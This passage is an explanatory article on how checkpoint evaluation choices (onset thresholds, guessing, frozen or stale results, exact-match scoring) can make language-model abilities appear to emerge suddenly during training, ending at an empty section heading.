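# Evaluation artifacts that make capabilities appear sudden during training

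## How researchers decide when a model gained an ability

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its first training, called pretraining, starts from random weights, the numbers that determine the network's output, and adjusts them a little at each of many thousands of steps. To find out when a model gained an ability, such as making a verb agree with its subject, researchers test copies of the model saved during pretraining. They often report abrupt gains, in which scores stay low for much of training and then rise within a short stretch. Some of these jumps reflect a real change in the model, but others are evaluation artifacts, which are patterns caused by the test's questions, scoring or record-keeping.

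### Saving and testing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. In a checkpoint study, researchers save checkpoints during a training run, test each one on the same items (questions or tasks), and arrange the results in training order. The results for one item, or one small group of items, across all checkpoints form an evaluation row. Researchers then apply an onset rule to the row, for example "accuracy above 50% at three consecutive checkpoints", and the first checkpoint that meets the rule is the onset. If the ability did not appear at that checkpoint, the row has a false onset.

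The starting checkpoint is the copy of the model saved before the training under study begins. In pretraining, this copy has random weights, so passing a test at that point cannot be the result of learning. In later training, such as fine-tuning on instructions, it is a base model that may already have the ability.

Many checkpoint studies use Pythia, a public set of models. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 of them, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. At each size, one model was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and training lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. The team saved each model at step 0, at the ten powers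 of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps to the end, giving 154 checkpoints per model.

The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can tell when an ability appeared. An ability first seen at step 1,000 could have appeared at any point after step 512. Most studies also test only some of the checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of the 154, and from step 3,000 onward, the ones it uses are 10,000 steps apart. At that spacing, an ability that grew steadily over 8,000 steps could look like a sudden jump.

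A single run also can't show whether an ability would appear at the same point if someone trained the model again. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained models of five small sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine new random seeds for each size. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, here the starting weights and the make-up of each batch of text. The 45 new runs added about 7,000 checkpoints. Benchmark accuracy changed in much the same way across seeds and began to depart from chance level around step 1,000. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs were outliers, with sudden spikes in training error. On several harder benchmarks, no model did better than guessing.

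Results on single questions are less regular than benchmark averages. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ten seeds of each model size a prompt that a model can complete by repeating an earlier pattern. The seeds solved it at very different steps, and some of the smallest models never did. This variation is probably compatible with the more regular benchmark averages, since an average over hundreds of questions doesn't show when a model first solved each one.

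That experiment also helps separate two uses of "emergence". The word can mean that one model gains an ability during training, or that large finished models pass a task that small ones fail. Researchers dispute how much of the difference between large and small models comes from the choice of score. Some of it may come from timing. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models solved their tasks earlier on average, so a small model may fail because its training ended before the ability appeared. But a sharp difference between two finished models is not evidence that either changed suddenly during training.

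### From answers to scores

Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right, and researchers commonly use one of two methods to decide which items are right. Under exact match, the model writes an answer and a program checks whether it equals the reference answer. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues used exact match to score 91 small tasks, such as turning "run" into "running". Under forced choice, the program computes the probability the model assigns to each of a fixed set of answers and treats the most probable one as the model's choice. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), forced choice is more common in pretraining because models at that stage lack the question-and-answer format that exact match needs.

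Researchers can also record log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If the answer has several tokens, they add up the tokens' log-probabilities. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that log-probability can change while accuracy does not. Suppose a question has four options, and the probability of the right one climbs from 0.10 to 0.34 while a wrong one stays at 0.35. Accuracy on that question stays at zero, then goes to one when the right option's probability reaches 0.36.

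Any score needs a baseline for comparison. The chance level is the score expected from guessing, which depends on the answer format. It is 50% with two options, 25% with four, and close to zero when the model must write an open answer. The untrained score is what a model with random weights gets, and it can differ from the chance level. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to an untrained model and found that the next token it predicted most often came up 58.5 times as often as the top token would under uniform guessing. With another random seed, a different token was the most common.

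*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) shows that some modern ways of setting the initial weights make all tokens almost equally likely. Even then, an untrained model may not score at chance. If each of V tokens has probability 1/V, an answer of k tokens has log-probability −k log V, so the answer with the fewest tokens always scores highest unless the scorer corrects for length. If the right answers tend to be short, the untrained model scores above chance. In *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), untrained models scored about 42% on a test of keeping track of objects, far above chance.

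### Onset rules

The simplest rule is an absolute threshold, which dates an ability's onset to the first checkpoint where the score reaches a fixed value. That value has to be well above chance. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) sets it at 80% on BLiMP, a grammar test that pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, so guessing scores 50%. For a single prompt, Baherwani and colleagues use the first checkpoint where the correct token is the model's most likely output.

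A relative threshold marks the onset of an ability at the point where a model's score on a task first reaches a set fraction of its maximum score on that task. This adapts to hard tasks, but it can assign an early onset to a model that does poorly on them. If a model peaks at 55% on a two-choice test, half of its maximum is 27.5%. That is below the 50% expected by chance, so the rule would probably put the onset at step 0.

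Liu and colleagues used both absolute and relative thresholds to determine the order in which models acquired tasks. With an absolute threshold, the correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, where 1 would mean identical orders. The correlation was substantially lower with relative thresholds. They suspect this is because a weak model can reach a fraction of its own low maximum early without being able to do the task.

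A third kind of rule measures progress from the chance baseline to the row's best score. The model for it is a study of word learning by Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*. They trained four language models and tested each at about 200 steps on 611 words from a checklist of children's vocabulary. For each word they took up to 512 places where it occurs in unseen text and averaged the model's surprisal there. Surprisal is the negative log-probability in base 2, measured in bits, so lower is better. They fitted a smooth curve to each word's results and called the word learned where the curve crossed

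cutoff = (surprisal at chance + lowest surprisal reached) / 2.

The halfway cutoff for dating when a model learns a word follows research on children, which dates a word to the age at which 50% of children produce it. The analogy is loose, because the cutoff is a share of children in one case and a distance along a single model's curve in the other. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) still calls the halfway cutoff standard, and also averages over stricter ones.

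For example, one model's surprisal on the word "for" was 14.9 bits at chance and 4.4 bits at best, so the rule puts the cutoff at 9.65 bits, a probability of about 1 in 800. "For" makes up more than one token in 800 in ordinary English, so a model that had learned only how common the word is, and not where it belongs, would pass. This could happen in practice, because Chang and Bergen found that their models went through an early stage of predicting from raw word frequencies. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) make a related criticism in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*. They point out that the score covers only places where the word occurs, so it doesn't test whether the model has learned where the word doesn't belong, which is also part of knowing a word.

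The choice of rule can greatly change the measured onset. When Chang and Bergen used the midpoint of the fitted curve instead of their cutoff, the onset of "for" was 10 to the power −9.6 steps, a tiny fraction of the first step. The upper end of that curve was at a surprisal of more than 150,000 bits. In a less extreme case, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) compares two rules on the same training runs. The onset at the midpoint of log-probability came 3 to 15 times earlier than the onset at 50% accuracy, and at that earlier point the models typically got 0–15% of answers right. The paper therefore dates abilities by accuracy.

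Thresholds also require a curve that mostly moves in one direction. Several of the scores that Ficarra and colleagues tracked did not, so they counted a word as learned at the point where its curve stabilized. Other researchers use the point of steepest rise, or fit straight segments to the curve and use the first bend, as *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) does.

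### Rows that give a wrong date

All of these rules assume that the row tracks the ability. The constructed table below shows six items at six Pythia checkpoints, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Onset is the first checkpoint with a pass.

| Item | Step 0 | 64 | 512 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 143,000 | Onset | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | The model learned the ability |
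| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 512 | The right answer is also the commoner word |
| Frozen, always passed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | The scorer accepts any output |
| Frozen, never passable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | The answer key is wrong |
| Frozen, not re-run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Someone copied the final model's pass to every column |
| Lucky pass at the start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A correct guess between two options, then learning |

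A live item requires the ability, and its result can change as the model learns. A model can pass a trivial item without the ability. Results on a trivial item can still improve during training, as they do in the table, where the model is learning word frequencies. Real benchmarks can be partly trivial. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the right ending to a short passage from four options, so chance is 25%. The models in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* chose correctly 36% of the time with the passage and 31% without it, so six of their eleven points above chance did not depend on reading the passage.

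A frozen item has the same recorded result at every checkpoint. An item that always passes looks the same in the table as one that nobody re-ran, and only the test's code or logs would show which is which. An item that can never be passed has no onset, but it can still distort a study. Liu and colleagues group tasks that never reach the threshold at the end of the order, so a faulty item would count among the last skills to appear.

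A test item may be sound even if the model's result on it never changes during training. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked a small model's results on BLiMP during training and found many types of sentence pair that the model got wrong early and never recovered on, and even more that it got right from the start and continued to get right.

Requiring three passes in a row and dating the onset to the first of them corrects the lucky row to step 1,000 but doesn't change the frozen and trivial rows. Results can also switch between passing and failing for reasons unrelated to learning, such as random sampling of the model's answers. Researchers can measure this variation with an unchanged-model control, in which they repeatedly test a model that receives no training in the same way as they test the trained one.

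### Why the timing matters

The order in which a model gains abilities is evidence about how it learns. If one ability always precedes another, the second may depend on the first. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, compares this with the milestones that psychologists use to study how infants learn language. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train models on limited text, requires entrants to submit intermediate checkpoints, partly so that researchers can compare the models' progress with children's.

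Forecasting is the more practical use. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) want a science of training that lets researchers predict a model's properties before a run ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce chosen properties. They cite earlier work in which a model's intermediate checkpoints predicted what it would memorize better than smaller, fully trained models did. Liu and colleagues suggest that if models learn skills in a stable order, researchers could use that order as a timetable to check whether a model is ahead of schedule or behind. A false onset would make a model look ahead of schedule when it had not learned the skill.

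Their own results show how much can depend on a few onset dates. They expected tasks that combine two skills to emerge no earlier than the skills themselves, and that held in 54 of 76 cases. In three of the exceptions, the combined task emerged before both of its parts, and all three involved the same simple task, giving the first letter of a word. A mistimed onset for that one task would help produce this pattern, but so would a model finding another route to the combined answer. The order of onsets alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

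## How guessing and unchanging items produce a false onset

A model that has learned nothing can still get an onset date, because some of its guesses will be right. Unchanging items can also produce a false onset or shift a real one. The examples below use simple arithmetic to show how large these effects are. They are hypothetical unless attributed to a study.

### Lucky passes

Suppose a model guesses on one question with four options, and researchers test it at ten checkpoints. It fails each test with probability 0.75. If the guesses are independent, the probability of at least one pass is

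1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 0.94.

A rule that takes the first pass as the onset would record a false onset for about 94 of every 100 such questions, mostly at early checkpoints. The share of questions with a recorded onset would be 25% at the first checkpoint, 44% by the second, 58% by the third and 68% by the fourth. A plot of these shares would look like a learning curve, although the model's accuracy is 25% throughout.

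A first hitting time is the time at which a random process first reaches a given state. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, give the example of the number of rocket launches needed to put a certain number of satellites in orbit. A lucky onset is the simplest case, the wait for one success. When a model guesses among four options, its first correct answer takes four checkpoints on average.

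Rows with more items are harder to pass by guessing. Take a row of 20 four-option items and a threshold of 50%, so that the model needs at least ten right answers. The probability of guessing that many at one checkpoint is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(20−k), summed from k = 10 to 20, ≈ 0.014,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 20. Over ten independent checkpoints the probability rises to about 13%, so a study with 50 such rows should expect six or seven false onsets. Small details of the rule matter here. If the rule asks for more than 50%, the model needs 11 right answers, and the expected number of false onsets falls to about two.

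Testing more checkpoints dates an onset more precisely but also creates more chances for guessing to produce a false one. Over all 154 Pythia checkpoints, the same 20-item row would have an 88% chance of reaching 50% at least once by guessing.

### Requiring several passes in a row

Many studies guard against luck by requiring the score to stay above the threshold. The constructed table below gives the probability that a model that only guesses meets each rule at least once in ten independent checkpoints.

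| Row | One pass | Two in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One two-option item | 99.9% | 86% | 51% |
| One four-option item | 94% | 39% | 9.6% |
| 20 four-option items, at least 10 right | 13% | 0.17% | 0.002% |

Requiring three in a row nearly eliminates false onsets for the 20-item row, but still leaves one about half of the time for a single two-option item. A longer run would make false onsets rarer. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing among five options would get a question right ten times out of ten with probability 0.0000001. But in a checkpoint study, a long run can't confirm an ability that appears near the end of training.

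The chance that guessing produces a false onset depends on the rule for declaring one, as some of the tasks that Liu and colleagues used show. Three of their logic tasks have 12 questions each, with answers such as "True". A model that had learned to reply "True" or "False" but not how to choose between them would get more than half of the 12 right at 39% of checkpoints. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints per model, so if the guesses were independent, a false onset would be almost certain under a 50% threshold. Under the 80% threshold they used for their main results, the probability would be 32%. They also tried requiring 80% at three consecutive checkpoints, which would cut the probability to about 1 in 8,000.

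Lucky passes probably didn't distort the overall ordering of tasks much. The correlation between two models' task orders averaged 0.86 with the 50% threshold and 0.79 with the strictest rule, and random false onsets would lower it by falling at different points in different models. A high correlation is weaker evidence against distortion from trivial and frozen items, because those can produce the same false onset in every model.

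*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model solved during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a later stage of training in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the right ones. It sampled 256 answers per problem at each checkpoint and counted a problem as solved if at least one was right. Of 265 problems that the base model had not solved, 134 (50.6%) counted as solved at one or more of six checkpoints, but only 68 (25.7%) did so at two in a row. Luck may not explain the whole difference, because a model could also solve a problem for the first time at the last checkpoint, or learn to solve it and then lose the ability.

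The same study calculates how many right answers are needed to distinguish a newly solved problem from sampling noise. If the model's success rate has not changed, a right answer among the 512 samples from the two checkpoints is equally likely to come from either. The probability that all c right answers come from the later checkpoint is therefore about (1/2)^c. A single right answer is very weak evidence. Five are needed to bring the probability below 5%, and seven to bring it below 1%.

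### When guesses are not independent

Neighboring checkpoints share most of their training, so a model may give the same wrong or lucky answer at several of them. In the extreme case, a model that has learned nothing chooses option B every time. If B is right on a quarter of the questions, the model passes those and fails the rest at all ten checkpoints. The false-onset rate is then 25%, whether the rule requires one pass or three.

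A less extreme model might keep its previous answer with probability 0.9 at each new checkpoint and otherwise guess again. On a four-option item, the probability of at least one pass falls from 94% to 40% because the model makes fewer fresh guesses, but the probability of three passes in a row rises from 9.6% to 32%. Requiring three passes in a row therefore removes only about a fifth of the false onsets, compared with about nine-tenths when the model guesses afresh at every checkpoint.

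Guesses can also depend on each other within a checkpoint. If B is the right answer to ten of the 20 items, a model that always chooses B scores 50% from the start.

An untrained model may not choose any of the options. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tests whether a model can locate a disturbance to its own internal activity by answering A or B. At step 0, Olmo3.1-32B never gave either letter. It did from the next checkpoint on, but its accuracy stayed around chance for most of pretraining. If a scorer counts any output besides A or B as wrong, measured accuracy in a case like this rises from zero to about 50% when the model learns the answer format, well before it can do the task.

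*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses an onset rule that deals with several of these problems. The rule dates when a simple classifier can recover categories of words from Pythia's output weights. Guessing would score 50%, so the classifier has to reach 55%, or five points above its score at step 0 if that is higher, and stay there at the next two checkpoints. The study also ran the classifier on shuffled labels to measure its score when there was nothing to find.

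### Frozen items

Consider a test of 100 items, of which models always pass 40, never pass 30, and can learn the other 30. If a is the share of live items that the model passes, its accuracy is

accuracy = 0.40 + 0.30a.

Accuracy can only range from 40% to 70%. The table shows how many live items the model must pass to meet various onset rules, assuming it eventually passes all 30.

| Onset rule | Accuracy needed | Live items passed at onset |
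|---|---|---|
| Half the row's maximum | 35% | 0 of 30 (met at the start) |
| 50% | 50% | 10 of 30 |
| 80% of the row's maximum | 56% | 16 of 30 |
| 65% | 65% | 25 of 30 |
| 80% | 80% | Never met |

So the model reaches a threshold of 50% when it has learned a third of what it can learn, and 65% when it has learned five-sixths. It meets a threshold of half the maximum score at the first checkpoint, whatever it goes on to learn. A researcher who sees only the total score can't tell how much the model had learned by the onset.

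Frozen items also make lucky passes more likely, because they already supply most of the points the model needs. If the live items have four options, a model that guesses gets 7.5 of them right on average, for an expected starting score of 47.5%. It needs ten right to reach 50%. The probability of guessing at least ten is 20% at any one checkpoint, and the probability of doing so at least once in ten independent checkpoints is 89%. On a test of 100 live four-option items, the probability of reaching 50% by guessing is less than one in a million at any checkpoint.

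Measuring progress from the starting score can remove this problem, because the frozen items add the same amount to every score and cancel out. If the live items start at zero and the total score rises from 40% to 70%, the halfway point is 55%, which the model reaches when it passes half of the live items. If the researcher measures from a chance level of zero instead, the halfway point is 35%, which is below the starting score.

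Relative rules can fail completely on rows that contain only frozen items. If a row is at zero throughout, half of its maximum is also zero, so the rule, read literally, puts the onset at the first checkpoint. An item that no model can pass would then appear to be the first skill learned. Liu and colleagues dropped rows with almost no variation before one analysis, in which they predicted learning curves. The dropped rows were mostly tasks that involved reversing a word, and the models usually scored zero on them throughout.

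An item that scores zero at every checkpoint may be valid but too hard for the model. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested 20 checkpoints on 20 examples from each family of puzzles. For one model, scores improved on 164 families, fell on one and stayed at zero on 11. Those 11 might have faulty answer keys or just be too hard. Small samples can also hide a weak ability, since a model that solves 10% of a family's puzzles would score zero out of 20 about 12% of the time.

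Relative rules are also sensitive to a single unusual score. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, first dated each onset to the point where the score reached half of the run's maximum, but outliers made this rule fail twice, once in a Pythia model late in training. Suppose the scores at five checkpoints are 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 60%. Half of the maximum is 30%, so the onset is at the third checkpoint. If a later score jumps to 96%, the threshold becomes 48% and the onset moves to the fourth checkpoint, although the earlier scores haven't changed. Howe switched to fixed thresholds and, for small language models trained from scratch, required the score to meet the threshold at two consecutive tests.

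Items that get worse can also hide improvement in others. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a total can look flat and then rise suddenly if easy items get worse while hard ones improve. For example, suppose half of a test is easy, with scores of 80%, 70%, 60%, 60% and 60% at five checkpoints, and half is hard, with scores of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The total is 45% at the first three checkpoints, then 50% and 55%. The total seems to start improving after the third checkpoint, but the hard items improved at the same rate throughout.

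### Stale results

A stale result is an old result recorded again as though it came from a new test. This could happen if a program stores results under a model's name and reuses them for every checkpoint of that model. In the constructed example below, the model's true score rises by ten points every 1,000 steps.

| | Step 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
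| True score | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| First result copied forward | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Last result copied back | 10% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Both faulty records show a single jump of 50 points, although the model improved in five equal steps. With a threshold of 30%, the true onset is step 2,000. Copying the first result forward moves the measured onset to step 5,000, and copying the last result back moves it to step 1,000.

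Requiring three passes in a row doesn't solve the problem. The record with the last result copied back meets that rule, and its stable high scores may make the early date look more reliable. The record with the first result copied forward has only one pass, so it has no onset under the rule. Adding more items makes lucky passes rarer but not stale results, because the copying affects every item in the row.

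### Why a single item can only jump

A single item scored pass or fail has two possible values, so the only change its row can show is a change of 100 percentage points. This is true however gradually the model learns, as in the earlier example of a right answer whose probability climbed slowly from 0.10 to 0.36. Zhao writes such a score as A = 1 if z > τ and A = 0 otherwise, where z is a hidden score and τ is the threshold for a pass. (Answers of several tokens can make scores sharper still, because every token has to be right.)

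The jump shows when z crossed τ, but its sharpness doesn't show how fast z was rising. Researchers can learn more from how the onsets of many items are spread across checkpoints. If 20 items switch from fail to pass at 20 different checkpoints, their average rises five percentage points at a time. If all 20 switch at the same checkpoint, the average jumps too, which is better evidence of a sudden change, provided the results are not stale.

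Baherwani and colleagues found that prompts for the same task had different onsets, and they suggest that a model may learn to carry out a procedure before it learns all the situations where it applies. They also plotted the probability of the correct token, which stayed very small and then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints. This is evidence of a sudden change that pass/fail results alone could not provide.

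### Rows that pass at the start

If a row meets the onset rule at the first checkpoint tested, the rule gives the date of that test, which may be long after the model gained the ability. Lee and Whitmore define the first hitting time as

S = inf{t : X(t) ∈ B},

the earliest time t at which the process X is in the target set B. Their definition assumes that X starts outside B, and a row that starts with a pass violates that assumption. Statisticians call such a case left-censored, meaning that the event happened before observation began. The data give only a latest possible date for it.

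Medical studies often face this problem. *Associations between infant growth and pubertal onset timing* treats a girl who had already reached a stage of puberty at her first exam as left-censored, one who had not reached it by her last exam as right-censored, and one who reached it between two exams as interval-censored. Checkpoint rows fall into the same three groups. A row that fails at step 9,000 and passes at step 10,000 has an onset between those steps, and a row that never passes has an onset after training ends, or none.

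In pretraining, a pass at step 0 must come from a guess, a trivial item or a frozen one, so it is not left-censored. But rows can be left-censored in a study that begins testing at step 1,000, or in any study of later training.

Suppose researchers follow 100 skills during fine-tuning. The base model already has 60, learns 30 more, and never learns the last ten. If the researchers drop the first 60, they will report that fine-tuning produced 75% of the skills studied (30 of 40), when it produced 30% of the original 100. If they keep the 60 and give them an onset of zero, the median onset is also zero, and most of the skills seem to appear as soon as fine-tuning begins. A more accurate chart would show the share of skills present rising from 60% to 90%, with no onset dates for the first 60.

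*Bias Due to Left Truncation and Left Censoring in Longitudinal Studies* (2011) examines the first of these mistakes using data on menopause. In its simulations, ignoring people who had already passed a milestone could cause substantial bias and make the estimates look much more precise than they were. Statistical corrections reduced the bias but were unstable when a large share of people were missing. The study recommends recording who has already passed the milestone and keeping them in the data as left-censored cases.

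The second mistake resembles an example in *Cohort and Case–Control Studies*, where a person who developed diabetes years before entering a database appears to be newly diagnosed. Researchers usually address this by requiring a period of earlier records for each person. For a fine-tuned model, the equivalent is to test checkpoints from the base model's pretraining, if the developer has released them.

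Some passes at the start will still be guesses. If the 100 skills had one four-option question each and the base model passed 60, probably about 47 of those passes reflected skills it had and about 13 were lucky guesses. Treating all 60 skills as left-censored would wrongly count the guessed ones as already learned.

Giving many rows the same onset can also make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose two models start with the same 60 of 100 skills and learn the other 40 in unrelated orders. With the 60 tied at zero, the expected rank correlation between the two orders is 0.92, almost all of it from agreement about which skills were present at the start.

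Ties at the end have the same effect. If 20 of 100 tasks never emerge in either model and the other 80 emerge in unrelated orders, the expected correlation is still 0.48. Liu and colleagues' ordering has such ties, so part of the agreement they found with absolute thresholds may reflect which tasks the models learned at all. Such ties might also help explain why the average correlation fell to 0.53 when they set the threshold at half of each task's maximum score. Every task with a score above zero reaches half of its own maximum, so few tasks would be tied at the end.

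### A binary search that finds the wrong date

Testing every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes use binary search. They test the middle checkpoint, then repeat the process on the earlier checkpoints if the model passes or the later ones if it fails. This works when the results change from fail to pass and never change back.

Suppose a model has checkpoints every 1,000 steps from 0 to 15,000 and learns to answer a four-option question at step 12,000. Before that it guesses, and only its guess at step 7,000 is right.

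| Test | Step | Result | Where the onset seems to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fail | After step 0 |
| 2 | 15,000 | Pass | Steps 1,000–15,000 |
| 3 | 7,000 | Pass (lucky) | Steps 1,000–7,000 |
| 4 | 3,000 | Fail | Steps 4,000–7,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | Fail | Steps 6,000–7,000 |
| 6 | 6,000 | Fail | Step 7,000 |

The search returns step 7,000, which is 5,000 steps too early. All six results fit a clean onset at that step, so the record shows no sign of an error. The search never tested steps 8,000 to 11,000, where failures would have revealed the mistake.

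A binary search is less likely to return a false onset because of luck than a full sweep that takes the first pass as the onset. Assuming a fail at step 0, a model that guesses until step 12,000 would pass at one or more of the 11 checkpoints in between with probability 96%. The search tests only two of those checkpoints, at steps 7,000 and 11,000, unless the model passes one of them by luck, so it goes wrong with probability 44%. However, a full sweep lets researchers see the later fails and apply a stricter rule. Testing the two checkpoints after the one that a search returns would catch many of the same errors with little extra testing.

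The risk is much smaller when the model has to produce the right token from its whole vocabulary, as in the binary searches that Baherwani and colleagues ran on Pythia. They also checked that models didn't go back to wrong answers. But a model can lose an ability it really had. Howe found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model's score for induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. With a threshold of 0.5, a binary search that tested the checkpoint with the low score would discard every earlier checkpoint and date the ability later than the model first gained it.

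## Comparisons of model sizes: how much the choice of score explains

The best-known argument that emergence can be an artifact concerns finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes tasks on which scores stay near zero or chance up to some model size and then rise. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that such jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. The same argument applies to checkpoints, with training steps in place of model size.

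### Why long answers make gradual gains look abrupt

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. Under exact match, every token has to be right. If errors on different tokens are independent,

accuracy ≈ p^L.

The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The table compares the two scores.

| p (accuracy on one token) | Five-token accuracy | Twenty-token accuracy | Expected wrong tokens out of five |
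|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 0.004% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.08% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.2% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.5 |

As per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, accuracy on five-token answers rises from 3% to 59%. The first step adds 5 points and the last adds 26. If we define onset as 50% accuracy, the ability would appear at p = 0.5 for one-token answers, 0.87 for five tokens and 0.97 for twenty. Three tasks that need the same skill at each token would therefore seem to emerge at different times, with the shortest answers first.

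Schaeffer and colleagues derive single-token accuracy, p, from a model's loss, the average negative log-probability it assigns to the correct token. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If it follows (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative, then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly with N. They use this formula only as an illustration, and they acknowledge that token errors aren't independent. If a model got either every token in an answer right or every token wrong, five-token accuracy would equal p and rise no more sharply. Real tasks probably fall between that case and full independence.

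A short test makes the jump look even sharper because it can miss a weak ability. A model with a true accuracy of 3% would score zero about 54% of the time on a 20-question test, but only about 0.2% of the time on a 200-question test.

### Rescoring earlier claims

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to reach the right answer, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions, and on the larger test even the smallest models had accuracy above chance.

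Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most five of the 39 scores used there showed any sign of emergence. In a hand-labeled list of emergent abilities, over 92% appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, which checks whether the model's most probable option is the right one. That figure partly depends on how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more direct test with LaMDA, a family of models from Google. They picked tasks on which its multiple-choice accuracy jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

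They also produced jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt gains. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, at several sizes. The error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. In a second experiment, models labeled sequences of handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily, but the share of sequences with every character right jumped.

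The image experiments show that a choice of score can create a jump, and the GPT-3 and LaMDA results make it likely that this happened in some published cases. Schaeffer and colleagues thought the choice of score was "likely wholly responsible" for the claimed abilities, though they added that language models could still have emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already reported that on three tasks, models of up to 27 billion parameters got almost everything wrong even while their loss was improving.

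### When only the exact answer counts

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under another score but argues that the jumps still matter. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be an arbitrary and poor measure of whether the model can add. Wei adds that a smooth score would be most useful if it could predict when exact answers will become reliable, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

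Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* makes a similar point with the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jump height rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle, because one wrong step in a chain of reasoning can spoil the answer. Researchers may also not know how to split a task into steps until a model can already complete the task.

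These replies are arguments for exact match as a measure of usefulness. They don't show that anything changed abruptly inside the model, so they are compatible with most of what Schaeffer and colleagues found. The point where exact-match scores start to rise is a reasonable estimate of when a model became able to give whole answers, but a poor estimate of when it began to learn the skill.

A stronger objection is that some jumps remain under continuous scores. Wei's example is writing words in the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a sharp bend. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their pretraining loss. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, models of three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The same threshold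 appeared whether the team used accuracy, the probability of the right option or the Brier score. Scores climbed gradually once they were above chance, so the results show a late start under all three scores but not a sudden leap after it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. One exception comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who found sharp rises in correct-token probability within single training runs as well as across model sizes.

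### Runs that split into two groups

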